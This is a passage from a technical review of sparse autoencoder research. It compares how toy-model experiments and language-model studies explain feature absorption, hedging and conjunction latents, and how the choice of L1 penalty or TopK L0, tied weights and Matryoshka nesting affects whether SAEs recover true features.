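The experimenters then made feature 12 a parent of features 5 and 7, so that it fired whenever either of them did. They chose feature 12 because it was too weak to get its own latent. They tested this version only with tied weights, which had prevented absorption when there were enough latents. This time, the latents for features 5 and 7 each included part of feature 12 and a small negative amount of the other child feature.

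Both effects follow from the squared error. Feature 12 has strength 8, so a latent that pointed exactly along feature 7 would leave an error of 64 each time feature 7 fired, because it would miss feature 12. Pointing partly towards feature 12 reduces this error. But when features 5 and 7 fire together, both latents add their portion of feature 12, which is present only once. The negative components reduce this double counting.

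The distribution of activations had a single peak for each of the three clean latents and four peaks for each of the two mixed ones. The latent for feature 7 fires strongly when feature 7 is present and weakly when feature 12 occurs without it, and each of these levels splits in two depending on whether feature 5 is also present. Mixed latents in an SAE trained on a language model could also have several peaks, although the experimenters suspect that the peaks would overlap.

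In another version, the parent was feature 6, which has the highest *pa*². The SAE then used two latents for mixtures of features 5, 6 and 7, which freed one for feature 3. Ranking by *pa*² would have given that latent to feature 9, but feature 3 comes first in the last column of the table. This is weak evidence that the offset affects which features an SAE keeps, because a slightly different ramp of probabilities would also put feature 3 ahead. Squeezing the 20 features into 19 dimensions, where they overlap slightly, gave a noisier version of the same mixture.

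### A single latent

*Broken Latents* tests whether an even narrower SAE, with only one latent, avoids the problem. Such an SAE cannot give the children their own latents, so it might simply represent the parent. The test uses four features of strength 1. The parent fires on 30% of inputs, and each of its two children fires on 40% of the inputs that contain the parent. The fourth feature is independent and fires on 20% of inputs.

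The single latent merged the parent with both children and left out the independent feature. Its encoder and decoder pointed in almost the same direction, and tying them made almost no difference. Merging lowers the error because each child fires 40% of the times the parent does. When the parent fires, a latent for the parent alone leaves an average squared error of 0.8. Adding 0.4 of each child every time reduces the error to 0.48. If the encoder can point in the same direction as the decoder, the direction with the lowest error has a cosine similarity of about 0.83 with the parent and 0.40 with each child.

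*Feature Hedging* simplifies the problem to two features and one latent. In all four versions of this setup, feature 1 fires on a quarter of inputs. The versions differ only in how often feature 2 fires with it.

| Rate of feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Rate of feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | feature 1 only |
| 0.2 | 0 | feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
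| 0.2 | 0.1 | feature 1 plus some of feature 2 at λ = 0.001, feature 1 only at λ = 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso called this mixing "hedging". The sign of the mixture matches the sign of the difference between the first two columns. In the independent version, the decoder's offset learned 0.2 of feature 2, equal to that feature's firing rate, so the latent had nothing to correct. In the last version, feature 2 fires less often than usual when feature 1 is present, so the latent subtracts some of what the offset adds.

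In the second version, where feature 2 never fires alone, the latent's similarity to feature 2 was about a quarter of its similarity to feature 1. The direction with the lowest squared error gives a ratio of 0.24, so the SAE's solution was roughly optimal. Raising λ didn't reduce the feature 2 component, because the latent fires on the same inputs with or without it. It did in the third version, where a latent that includes some of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, which happens on 7.5% of inputs. A large enough penalty on these extra firings outweighs the reduction in squared error. In the last version, the subtraction never makes the latent fire on more inputs, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

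To check that squared error was responsible, the researchers calculated the loss of a single tied latent for every mixture of a parent and its child. When the parent appeared alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%, the loss was lowest between the parent and an equal mixture of the two. A λ of 0.1 gave the same minimum as a λ of zero.

### Hedging and conjunction latents

A hedged latent can come very close to a conjunction latent if its share of the child depends on how often the parent fires alone. In the calculation just described, the best latent has 0.30 of the child for each unit of the parent. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, so that both features fired on 30% of inputs and the parent alone on 10%, the best share rose to 0.85. If the parent never fired alone, the share would be 1, and the latent would have the same direction as a conjunction latent. A table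 of cosine similarities might therefore not distinguish a hedged latent from a conjunction latent.

The conjunction latent in the eight-latent SAE fires only when features 0 and 1 are both present, and separate latents cover the two features when they occur apart. A hedged latent, by contrast, fires whenever the parent feature is present, with or without the child, and no other latent represents the child. A conjunction latent reduces the loss only by lowering the sparsity penalty, whereas hedging lowers the squared error and so occurs even without a penalty. Adding latents therefore removes hedging, as the two-latent SAEs showed, but makes it possible for a conjunction latent to form.

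Absorption resembles the conjunction latent more than hedging does, because it reduces the sparsity penalty and needs a latent for each feature. It leaves the encoder and decoder mismatched, whereas hedging changes both in the same way. *Feature Hedging* argues that narrowing an SAE to reduce absorption will increase hedging.

The researchers also looked for hedging in SAEs trained on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond what would be expected along random directions. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. On Gemma, this movement was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below than at greater widths, and it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested.

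One example came from adding a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most to it fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. The two look like parent and child features, but no one can confirm this without a list of the model's features.

### Does a pair activate the latents of its parts?

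Bolik and colleagues tested a wider range of latent counts and used a different measure. They generated 10, 50 or 100 features in 50 dimensions, with directions as close to perpendicular as they could make them. Each feature fired independently on 20% of inputs at strength 1. They trained ReLU SAEs with 8 to 100 latents on 15 million vectors, using three random seeds per setting.

The test described earlier compares the latents that fire for a pair of features with the union of those that fire for each feature alone. Recall is the share of this union that fires for the pair, precision is the share of the pair's latents that are in the union, and the Jaccard score is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The table shows the scores that different dictionaries would produce.

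| Dictionary | Fires for feature 1 | Fires for feature 2 | Fires for both | Recall | Precision | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored | A | B | A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conjunction latent, parts silent | A | B | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conjunction latent, parts still firing | A | B | A, B, C | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Absorption | A | B | B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Bolik and colleagues plotted the scores against width, and most lay between 0.8 and 1.0. Scores were lowest on the data with 10 features, where recall and Jaccard score fell for narrow SAEs while precision stayed close to 1. Scores were higher overall on the 50-feature and 100-feature data, particularly for wide SAEs, with a similar dip at small widths.

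Some expected latents went silent, and no new ones replaced them. This does not fit a conjunction account, because a conjunction latent would have lowered precision, which barely changed. Bolik and colleagues suggest a distortion like hedging, in which mixed latents fall below their firing threshold when features combine. One difficulty with this explanation is that their features are independent, and the single-latent SAE in *Feature Hedging* did not hedge on independent features.

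The wide SAEs are better for finding conjunction latents, since an SAE with 100 latents for 10 features has 90 to spare. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair that has a conjunction latent and whose individual features' latents stay silent would lower all three averages by about 0.02. An average of 0.8 therefore allows at most nine such pairs. As in the eight-latent SAE, few of the spare latents seem to be used for pairs. The same test on the eight-latent SAE would give about 0.83, because one of its six pairs has a conjunction latent.

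With 100 features, the test gives little evidence about conjunction latents. There are 4,950 pairs, so even 100 latents that each represented a different pair would lower the average by only 2%. The test inputs are also unlike the training data, in which about 20 features are active at once. Only about one of the 15 million training vectors would have had two active features or fewer. However, Bolik and colleagues repeated the experiment with features that fired more often and less often, and found similar results.

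They also trained SAEs with 20 to 10,000 latents on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. All three scores were poor when the SAE had far fewer latents than features, and they rose sharply around the point where it had as many latents as features. With 5,000 features, the scores were already high for some SAEs with fewer latents than features. An SAE can therefore score high without having one latent per feature, and a high score does not show that its latents match the features.

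In a final version, the feature directions came from the decoder of an SAE trained on the language model Gemma 3 270M, chosen so that no two were very similar. Some extremely narrow SAEs scored well on these data, but Bolik and colleagues warn that this may be because many different inputs activated the same few latents. The worst scores came from SAEs with around 200 latents on data with 500 or more features. In these cases, pairs of features failed to activate some expected latents and also activated unexpected ones. Conjunction latents would produce this pattern, but so would latents that respond weakly to many features and cross their threshold only when two of them are present. Telling these apart would require comparing the decoder directions with the true features, which the union test does not do.

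## How does the amount of sparsity demanded change the result?

An experimenter can penalize activation, as L1 does, or fix the number of latents that may be active, as TopK does. Most of the toy experiments described so far used a penalty with weight λ. The effect of λ depends on the rest of the loss and on the data, so the same value can be mild in one study and severe in another, whereas a fixed number of active latents means the same thing in every study. But fixing the number removes the L1 penalty, so a conjunction latent no longer helps by reducing it. SAEs with a fixed number of active latents also mix features, but for a different reason.

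### Why a threshold in λ does not carry over

The calculations in earlier sections used a loss that sums the squared error over all the entries of the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues averaged the error over the entries instead, and Anders and colleagues divided it by the input's squared length. For each convention, the table converts a reported λ to the λ that would have the same effect in the summed loss on features of strength 1, when *m* features of strength *a* are active in *d* dimensions. The last two columns show the result for a reported λ of 0.01 and features of strength 1.

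| How the loss counts error | Equivalent λ | 2 active features, 50 dimensions | 11 active features, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed over entries | λ/*a* | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Averaged over entries | *d*λ/*a* | 0.5 | 1 |
| Divided by the input's squared length | *ma*λ | 0.02 | 0.11 |

These differences can reverse a result. In the parent-and-child calculation, a conjunction latent beat separate latents at λ = 0.01 only if fewer than 1.2% of the child's firings occurred without the parent. At λ = 0.5, the limit was 39%. If two studies used λ = 0.01 on the same 50-dimensional data, but one summed the error and the other averaged it, the first could learn separate latents and the second a conjunction latent.

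A single λ can also have different effects within one data set. The 20 features in *Broken Latents* had strengths from 1 to 20, so under a summed loss any λ is effectively twenty times as heavy for the weakest feature as for the strongest. When the loss divides by the input's squared length, the penalty on a pair of features also depends on which other features are active, and it is heavier when there are more of them.

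The λ of 0.02 that produced complete absorption in the 95% runs cannot be compared directly with the values from 0.01 to 1 tested in the colour-and-shape experiment. Converting both to one scale would help, but the thresholds would still differ because they depend on how often the features occur apart.

### A fixed number of active latents

*Sparse but Wrong*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (August 2025, listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026), studies the other kind of constraint. Most of its experiments use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that pools the activations from a whole batch of inputs and keeps the largest, *k* per input on average. An input with many features can then use more latents than an input with few, and L0 can be a non-integer such as 1.8.

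An L1 penalty rewards absorption, which Chanin and colleagues describe as firing one latent where the interpretable solution fires two. With a fixed *k*, the loss is only the squared error, apart from a term that revives dead latents. Firing one fewer latent then lowers the loss only if the SAE can use the freed slot for another feature it would otherwise leave out. If *k* is large enough for every active feature, absorption doesn't lower the loss.

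The comparison that matters is therefore between *k* and the true L0, the average number of true features active on an input.

### Too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* proves that mixing features lowers squared error when *k* is below the true L0, using a case with two perpendicular features. The SAE has two latents with tied weights and no biases, and only one latent may fire on each input. Suppose both features have strength 1. If each latent matches one feature, the SAE reconstructs either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, it has to leave one out, so the squared error is 1.

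Now turn the first latent by an angle θ towards feature 2. When feature 1 occurs alone, the latent no longer matches it, and the error rises from 0 to sin²θ. When both occur, the latent captures part of each, and the error falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ. For a small angle in radians, the cost is about θ² and the saving about 2θ, so a small turn lowers the average error whenever the two features ever occur together. The best angle satisfies

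$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,P(\text{both})}{P(\text{1 alone})}$$

In the paper's example, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%. The best first latent then has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with feature 1 and 0.53 with feature 2. The average error falls from 0.40 to 0.15.

Allowing too few active latents creates a much stronger incentive to merge features than the L1 penalty does. With the L1 penalty at λ = 0.1, merging a pair saved 0.056 each time the two features occurred together, but when only one latent can be active, a latent halfway between them saves 1. This helps to explain why, in these experiments, moderate correlations are enough to spoil the latents when *k* is too small, whereas the L1 penalty merged a parent and child completely only when the child rarely fired alone. The saving in error disappears once the SAE can fire a latent for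 every feature present, while the L1 saving remains however small λ is.

The proof requires only that the features sometimes occur together, which independent features also do, but the experiments found mixing only when the features were correlated. This is probably because the trained SAEs had a decoder offset, which the SAE in the proof lacked, so their latents had nothing to correct when the features were independent, as in the single-latent experiments.

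The smallest of these experiments used five perpendicular features with a true L0 of 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso correlated feature 0 with each of the other four and trained an SAE at an L0 of 1.8. At a correlation of 0.4, the latents for features 1 to 4 each contained some of feature 0, and at −0.4 each contained a negative amount of it. There was no mixing at zero correlation, and it grew steadily as the correlation moved away from zero in either direction. It also grew as they lowered L0 from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents barely resembled the true features. When they let the features overlap slightly, an L0 of 1.8 damaged the SAE too much to be useful, but an L0 of 1.9 produced the same pattern.

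### From three active latents to eight

*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier post on the same problem, shows what happens when an SAE's L0 is below or above the true L0. Its data have 20 perpendicular features, and the SAE has 20 latents. Feature 0 fires on 35% of inputs. Each of the others fires at its own base rate when feature 0 is present and at half that rate when it is absent, so all of them are positively correlated with feature 0. Feature strengths average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, a variation meant to keep absorption out of the experiment.

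| *k* | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 3 | More of feature 0 in every other latent than at *k* = 4, and the latents for features 1 to 10 completely broken |
| 4 | Feature 0 mixed into all the other latents, with the latents for features 1 to 5 the most damaged |
| 5 | All 20 true features |
| 6 | Some slightly wrong latents, with no systematic mixing |
| 8 | Most latents completely broken, still with no systematic mixing |

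The post gives the true L0 as roughly 5, but its probabilities, with base rates falling from 0.74 to 0.19, give an average of about 6.3. They would also make feature 1 fire more often than feature 0, although the post describes feature 0 as the most frequent. One of the printed rates is probably wrong. The results fit a true L0 of 5, because if it were 6.3, a *k* of 5 would have been too small and should have produced mixing.

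In another run, *k* fell slowly from 10 to 2 during training. While *k* was too high, the latents for rare features were the most damaged. The SAE learned the correct dictionary at *k* = 5, and below that the latents for common features began to break.

### When the correct dictionary has the higher error

The SAE trained at *k* = 5 had learned every true feature, so it could be used to test whether the loss favours the true features at *k* = 4. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* restricted this SAE to four active latents per input on average and compared it with the SAE trained at *k* = 4, whose latents mix features. The SAE with the true features had a mean squared error of 0.53, and the mixed one had 0.42. A better optimiser would therefore not have recovered the true features at *k* = 4, because they give a higher loss.

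*The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post that accompanied the paper, repeats the test with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The firing probabilities fall from 0.345 for feature 0 to 0.05 for feature 49, and a randomly generated correlation matrix makes each feature correlate positively with some features and negatively with others. The post gives the true L0 as 11, although an exactly linear fall in the probabilities would give 9.9. This time, the post compares SAEs of 50 latents, trained at a range of L0s, with a correct SAE built by hand by setting the encoder and decoder to the true features.

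At low L0, the trained SAEs reconstructed the inputs much better than the hand-built one. At an L0 of 1, the trained latents had almost no relation to the true features, and each mixed many of them. At an L0 of 11, the trained SAE matched the hand-built one exactly.

Mixed latents don't explain all of the gap at an L0 of 1. With the stated probabilities, an SAE that fires no latents and always outputs the average input would have a squared error of about 7.8. The hand-built SAE, which uses the true features and fires one latent per input, would have a higher error of about 8.5 if it had no offset. The comparison at *k* = 4 is better evidence that mixing lowers the error, because both SAEs had learned their offsets in training and *k* was only slightly too small.

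Papers that propose a new kind of SAE usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. *Sparse but Wrong* names Gao and colleagues and Rajamanoharan and colleagues among those who discuss this trade-off. In the toy models, when L0 is below the true value, a design that kept its latents closer to the true features would have higher error, so the plot would favor the wrong design. Above the true L0, many different dictionaries can reach almost zero error, so the plot is uninformative there too. These results don't show that any published ranking is wrong, but they do mean that lower error at the same L0 is not enough to show that an SAE has better latents. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations.

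### Too many active latents

With spare places in the budget, the squared error stops distinguishing between dictionaries. Suppose two perpendicular features *f*₁ and *f*₂ never occur together, so the true L0 is 1, but the SAE may fire two latents. Give the latents the decoder directions *f*₁ − ε*f*₂ and *f*₂ − ε*f*₁, where ε is any number from 0 up to but not including 1. When *f*₁ occurs with strength 1, the SAE can fire both:

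$$\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon^2}(f_1 - \varepsilon f_2) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon^2}(f_2 - \varepsilon f_1) = f_1$$

The reconstruction is exact for every ε, so gradient descent won't necessarily settle on ε = 0, the correct dictionary. If only one latent could fire, ε = 0 would be the only value that gives an exact reconstruction. The amount of mixing in this example is arbitrary, which is consistent with the lack of a systematic pattern at *k* = 6 and *k* = 8.

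An L1 penalty would rule these solutions out. With the decoder columns rescaled to length 1, the total activation for *f*₁ is √(1 + ε²)/(1 − ε), which is 1 at ε = 0 and about 1.49 at ε = 0.3. The penalty therefore favours the separate features here, whereas it favoured the conjunction when the features occurred together.

To make the effects of a low and a high *k* offset each other, the experimenters trained one SAE on the sum of two squared errors, one computed with *k* = 4 and the other with *k* = 8. With equal weights, the SAE had a latent for feature 0 but still visibly mixed features. With the *k* = 8 error weighted 20 times as heavily, it recovered all 20 true features, although neither *k* was correct. They attribute this to the *k* = 4 error keeping the SAE away from the arbitrary solutions and the *k* = 8 error removing the incentive to mix correlated features. They could tell that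 20 was a good weight only because they already knew the features.

### Estimating the right number

Without a list of true features, a researcher needs some other sign that L0 is wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes measuring how similar the decoder directions of different latents are, averaged over pairs. If several latents each contain some of feature 0, their directions become more alike, whether the shared amount is positive or negative. For example, if two latents each contain *s* units of feature 0 for every unit of their own feature, their cosine similarity is *s*²/(1 + *s*²), which is the same for *s* and −*s*. The researcher trains SAEs at a range of L0s and looks for the L0 at which the directions are least similar.

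In the 50-feature toy model, the similarity was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest at 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into 40 dimensions, which made the true directions overlap. They also trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50 features and expected them to represent the 25 most common ones, which have a true L0 of 7.6. The similarity was lowest at that value, so the right L0 depends on the number of latents. The latents were also cleanest at 7.6, but they still contained some of the features that had no latent, because the SAE was too narrow.

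Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the sweep with JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent fires only above its own learned threshold. Their sparsity penalty has an adjustable weight and flattens out as an activation grows, so it behaves more like a count of active latents than the L1 penalty does. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of weights. A badly chosen weight did less harm in this design, at least when the SAE had exactly as many latents as the data had features.

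On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best in tests that detect known concepts from a few latents. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, which suggests to the authors that most SAEs in use fire too few latents.

The August 2025 abstract of *Sparse but Wrong* presented the measure as a method for determining the correct L0, while the ICML abstract calls it a proxy that can help guide the search. The paper gives reasons for this caution. The curve sometimes has a broad, shallow minimum, so it is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at picking an exact value. The measure agrees less well with the concept tests when L0 is high, and using it requires training a series of SAEs. The paper also suggests that one L0 may be too high for some latents and too low for others, since the latents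 need not share a firing threshold. It considers only features that correspond to single directions, and its experiments cover only a few layers of two language models.

Setting *k* to the true L0 would not always favour the true features. When every vector in the colour-and-shape data contains a colour and a shape, the true L0 is 2, and a turned cross never needs more than two active latents either. A *k* of 2 would therefore not favour the true features over the pairs. Measuring the similarity between latents would not help, for the same reason that penalising it did not. When 75% of the vectors are one-hot and the amplitudes are independent, the true L0 is 1.25, but a turned cross needs two active latents on almost every vector. A BatchTopK SAE with *k* = 1.25 could therefore reconstruct those data exactly only by learning the true features.

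## Which changes to training recover the separate features?

Allowing the true number of active latents removes one cause of mixing, but nobody knows that number for a language model, and using it doesn't always favour the true features. Researchers have therefore also tested four changes to the loss or architecture on synthetic data, each meant to make separate features the better solution: a penalty on similar directions, shared encoder and decoder weights, a loss that discourages weak activations, and nested dictionaries. The penalty on similar directions did not recover the true features in the toy model where Anders and colleagues tried it. Each of the other three changes recovered them in some toy models but fails, or probably would fail, in others.

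### A penalty on similar directions

Till proposed adding the sum of the absolute cosine similarities between all pairs of learned directions to the loss. He preferred decoder directions because an encoder direction may have to tilt away from its feature to compensate for interference. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders and colleagues tried two versions on the colour-and-shape data. One used the average cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder columns, and the other used the average absolute cosine similarity. Neither made the SAEs more likely to find the true features.

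When the penalty kept the sign of each cosine, the SAEs learned the same diagonals as before. The six pairwise cosines of four unit vectors sum to at least −2, and to exactly −2 when the vectors sum to zero. Two opposed pairs of vectors sum to zero whichever way the pairs point, so the diagonals and the true axes both get the lowest possible penalty.

With absolute values, some SAEs learned the diagonals again. In others, two decoder columns collapsed onto the same direction and stayed there. If two latents both point right and the other two point up and down, the absolute cosines between one of the collapsed latents and the other three are 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. To become useful, that latent has to turn round and point left. After 45 degrees, its absolute cosines are all 0.71 and add up to 2.12. The post's calculation ends there, but the total keeps rising to 2.24 at about 63 degrees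 and returns to 1 only when the latent points left. The penalty therefore discourages the latent from turning. It also doesn't favour the cross, where the latents point in four different directions, because the total over all pairs is the same as in the collapsed arrangement.

Squaring the cosines doesn't solve this. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the squared cosines to the loss of an SAE trained on a language model's activations. In the two-dimensional toy, the cross has the lowest possible value of this penalty at every angle. The collapsed arrangement and four directions spaced 45 degrees apart have the same value.

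Anders and colleagues said that the penalty might still work in other models, and Till expected it to matter more with more dimensions and more varied features. The parent-and-child data support this. The conjunction latent that absorbs the parent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's latent, whereas correct latents are perpendicular. If the loss adds *c* times the absolute cosine similarity of each pair of latents, the penalty outweighs the benefit of absorption once *c* exceeds about λ times the probability that both features fire. With λ = 0.02 and a joint probability of 0.05, *c* would need to exceed about 0.001. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* lists an orthogonality loss as an idea for later work. But in a language model, some true features probably overlap, and the penalty would then push correct latents apart too.

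### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Tying the encoder and decoder weights stops a latent for one feature from switching off when a pair of features is present. It also rules out absorption, because both behaviors require a latent's encoder and decoder weights to differ. In absorption, the parent latent subtracts the child's strength in its encoder but not in its decoder.

The table lists six of the settings in which Chanin and colleagues tested tying. The tests with four and ten latents come from *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, and those with eight and five come from *Broken Latents*.

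| True features | Latents | Which features occur together | What the tied SAE learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, perpendicular | 4 | feature 1 fires only with feature 0 | all 4 features |
| 10, in nine dimensions | 10 | feature 1 fires only with feature 0 | all 10 features, with some reconstruction error |
| 4, perpendicular | 8 | all independent | all 4 features, and the other 4 latents died |
| 4, perpendicular | 8 | features 1 and 2 fire only with feature 0 | all 4 features |
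| 20, perpendicular | 5 | all independent | features 4 to 8 |
| 20, perpendicular | 5 | features 5 and 7 fire only with feature 12 | features 4, 6 and 8, and two mixed latents |

Untied SAEs absorbed the parent in the first two settings and learned a conjunction latent in the third. The error in the ten-feature test comes from overlap between features, whose cosine similarities are about ±0.1. When a neighbouring feature fires, a tied latent can activate at 0.1 even though its own feature is absent. A negative bias cancels this, but it also lowers the latent's activation when its own feature is present. An untied encoder can instead tilt away from the neighbouring features.

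*Broken Latents* attributes the success of tying to a bias towards perpendicular latents, since tied latents can reduce interference only by becoming perpendicular. An orthogonality penalty wouldn't fix the last row of the table, because the five latents there were already perpendicular to one another, including the two that mixed features.

Perpendicular latents can be wrong even when there are enough of them. For example, if a parent *f*₀ and a child *f*₁ both have strength 1, turning their two latents by 45 degrees makes one point along *f*₀ + *f*₁ and the other along *f*₀ − *f*₁. The turned latents reconstruct the parent exactly, with or without the child, and need no bias or difference between encoder and decoder. Their total activation is √2 in both cases. With correct latents, the total is 1 for the parent alone and 2 for both, so the average is 1 + *p*, where *p* is the share of the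 parent's firings that include the child. The turned latents therefore have the lower penalty when *p* is above √2 − 1, or about 41%.

In the four-feature test, *p* was 20%, well below this threshold. Even above the threshold, an SAE that starts close to the correct latents would probably keep them, because the total activation rises when they turn a little and falls only when they turn further. Training SAEs from a random start on data with more frequent child features would show whether they learn the turned latents.

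Tying the encoder and decoder doesn't rule out the turned cross in the two-dimensional colour-and-shape data either, because the cross's encoder and decoder directions already match. Chanin and colleagues had not tried tying on these data and warned that it might not help with combinations.

Some tied SAEs can also represent pairs when the colours and shapes are all perpendicular. A unit-length latent for "red triangle" scores 1.41 on a red triangle and 0.71 on a red circle or a blue triangle. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 sets the lower score to zero and leaves the higher one unchanged. Fifteen such latents would reconstruct all fifteen pairs exactly, with one latent active for each pair. In the eight-latent test, tying rules out conjunctions because the features also occur alone, and the latents for the single features can't switch off when the pair appears.

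The tied SAEs that still looked faulty on Gemma 2 2B used JumpReLU. Chanin and colleagues attribute the apparent faults to a shortage of latents, because an SAE on a language model almost certainly has fewer latents than the model has features. Feature pairs that rarely occur apart could be another cause.

Readers of *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* disagreed about whether to tie the weights in practice. One called untied weights "a weird hack", but warned that SAEs on real problems are much less sparse with tied weights. One of the experimenters replied that sparsity gained through absorption isn't worth having, and that some of a model's features may not be sparse anyway. Another reader pointed out that small toy models are often so symmetrical that tying solves problems it might not solve elsewhere but, when asked, knew of no specific case in which untied weights find better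 features. The experimenters suggested, as a compromise, a loss term that keeps the encoder and decoder similar but allows small differences.

### Discouraging weak activations

In the last setting in the table, only the mixed latents had several activation peaks, and *Broken Latents* bases an extra loss term on this difference. During training, the experimenters set each latent's threshold to 0.7 times its highest activation over the past 50 batches. When a latent fires below its threshold, the extra term pushes its direction to be perpendicular to that input. They train a tied SAE normally for 50 million samples, phase in the threshold and the extra term over the next 50 million, and stop at 150 million.

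Suppose the latent for feature 7 also contains its parent, feature 12, at half the weight. Feature 7 has strength 13 and feature 12 has strength 8. Ignoring the bias and the latent's length, the latent's score is 13 + 4 = 17 when both features are present and 4 when feature 12 occurs alone. The lower score is 24% of the higher one, far below the threshold, so the extra term removes feature 12 from the latent. With this loss, the SAE recovered all five features it had learned when the features were independent.

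The result was worse when the parent was feature 6, which ordinary tied training had mixed with its children, features 5 and 7. With the extra loss, the SAE learned clean latents for features 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 but none for feature 6, even though each occurrence of feature 6 left a squared error of 196. The experimenters suspect that the extra term kept the latent for feature 3 from moving to feature 6. When they put the 20 features into 19 dimensions, the SAE again learned clean latents for the same five features and none for feature 6.

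The loss relies on each feature having a nearly constant strength. If strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the colour-and-shape data, a correct latent fires below 0.7 of its maximum about 70% of the time, and the loss penalises it each time. Much smaller variation also causes this problem. With an average strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, a latent could easily reach 1.5 within 50 batches. Its threshold would then be 1.05, which is higher than more than half of its correct activations.

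The experimenters struggled to make the method work on language models. They suspect that the peaks overlap there, or that a latent contains too many absorbed features for the peaks to be separated. They also doubt that the highest peak always belongs to the feature a latent should represent. A reader pointed out two other complications that the experimenters agreed were missing from their toy data. A low activation might represent a model's uncertainty, and some features, such as the days of the week, lie on a circle. Either can produce weak activations or extra peaks without any absorption.

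### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries of different sizes at once, each contained in the next. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, number the latents and require the first *m* of them to reconstruct the input without the rest, for several values of *m*. With an L1 penalty, the loss is

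$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \beta_m\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z_{1:m}\rVert_1\right)$$

where *M* is the set of dictionary sizes and x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. The weights β are all 1 in the standard version. *Feature Hedging* adds them to the formula so that an experimenter can adjust each size separately.

The nesting penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent's latent and has weight β. If this latent is inactive whenever the child fires, the smallest dictionary cannot reconstruct the parent on those inputs, which adds about β(1 − λ/2)² to the loss. Absorption lowers the full dictionary's loss by only 0.586λ − λ²/4, so at λ = 0.1, complete absorption increases the total loss once β is above about 0.06.

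Bussmann and colleagues tested this on a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does. An ordinary SAE with 20 latents absorbed the parents. The Matryoshka SAE kept each parent's latent active whichever child was present, and its decoder directions matched the true features, with only small traces of others. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nesting, because only the Matryoshka SAE had a controller that adjusted its sparsity towards 1.23, the true average number of active features. No one could set this target for a language model, where the true average is unknown.

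*Broken Latents* objects that nesting assumes a very small SAE learns the parent correctly, whereas its single-latent SAE merged the parent with both children. This is compatible with the tree result if features in the tree rarely fire together, as their average of 1.23 active features suggests. In the single-latent test, each child accompanied the parent 40% of the time. *Broken Latents* expects less mixing when the parent fires much more often alone than with any one child. It warns against assuming that Matryoshka latents are true features, but still calls hierarchical designs worth pursuing.

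*Feature Hedging* proposes that an intermediate β could balance merging against absorption, because merging adds some of the child to the parent latent's encoder and absorption subtracts it. In its test, a parent feature fires on 25% of inputs, three child features each fire on 15% of the parent's firings, and the smallest dictionary has one latent. With β = 0, the SAE showed absorption. When only the smallest dictionary's loss trained the parent's latent, that latent merged in the children. With β = 0.25, the latents stayed nearly perfect. But training started from the correct dictionary, so the result shows that this dictionary is stable, not that training would find it from a random start.

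A single β can't always balance every feature, because how much of a child feature merging adds to the parent's latent depends on how often the child fires when the parent does. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suggest learning a separate coefficient for each latent.

These tests all concern parent and child features. For independent sets such as colours and shapes, the effect of nesting depends on how many pairs there are. With five colours and three shapes, a dictionary of eight latents can represent each colour and shape separately and reconstruct every input. If a later latent for "red triangle" turned off the latents for red and triangle, the dictionary of eight would fail to reconstruct both features on those inputs, so nesting discourages a latent for the pair.

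With two colours and two shapes in the plane, nesting makes no difference. Every version of the data looks the same after a quarter turn, so a latent accounts for the same average squared length whichever way it points. So if the four latents form a cross, each nested dictionary has the same squared error at every angle, and only the L1 penalty determines whether the latents learn the true features or the pairs.

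Bussmann and colleagues measured combinations only on Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they took the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any other latent's, then averaged these values. The Matryoshka SAEs scored substantially lower than the other designs, which they interpret as less composition. *C²R* (2026) uses the same measure and reports that a penalty encouraging consistency across samples reduces composition on language models.

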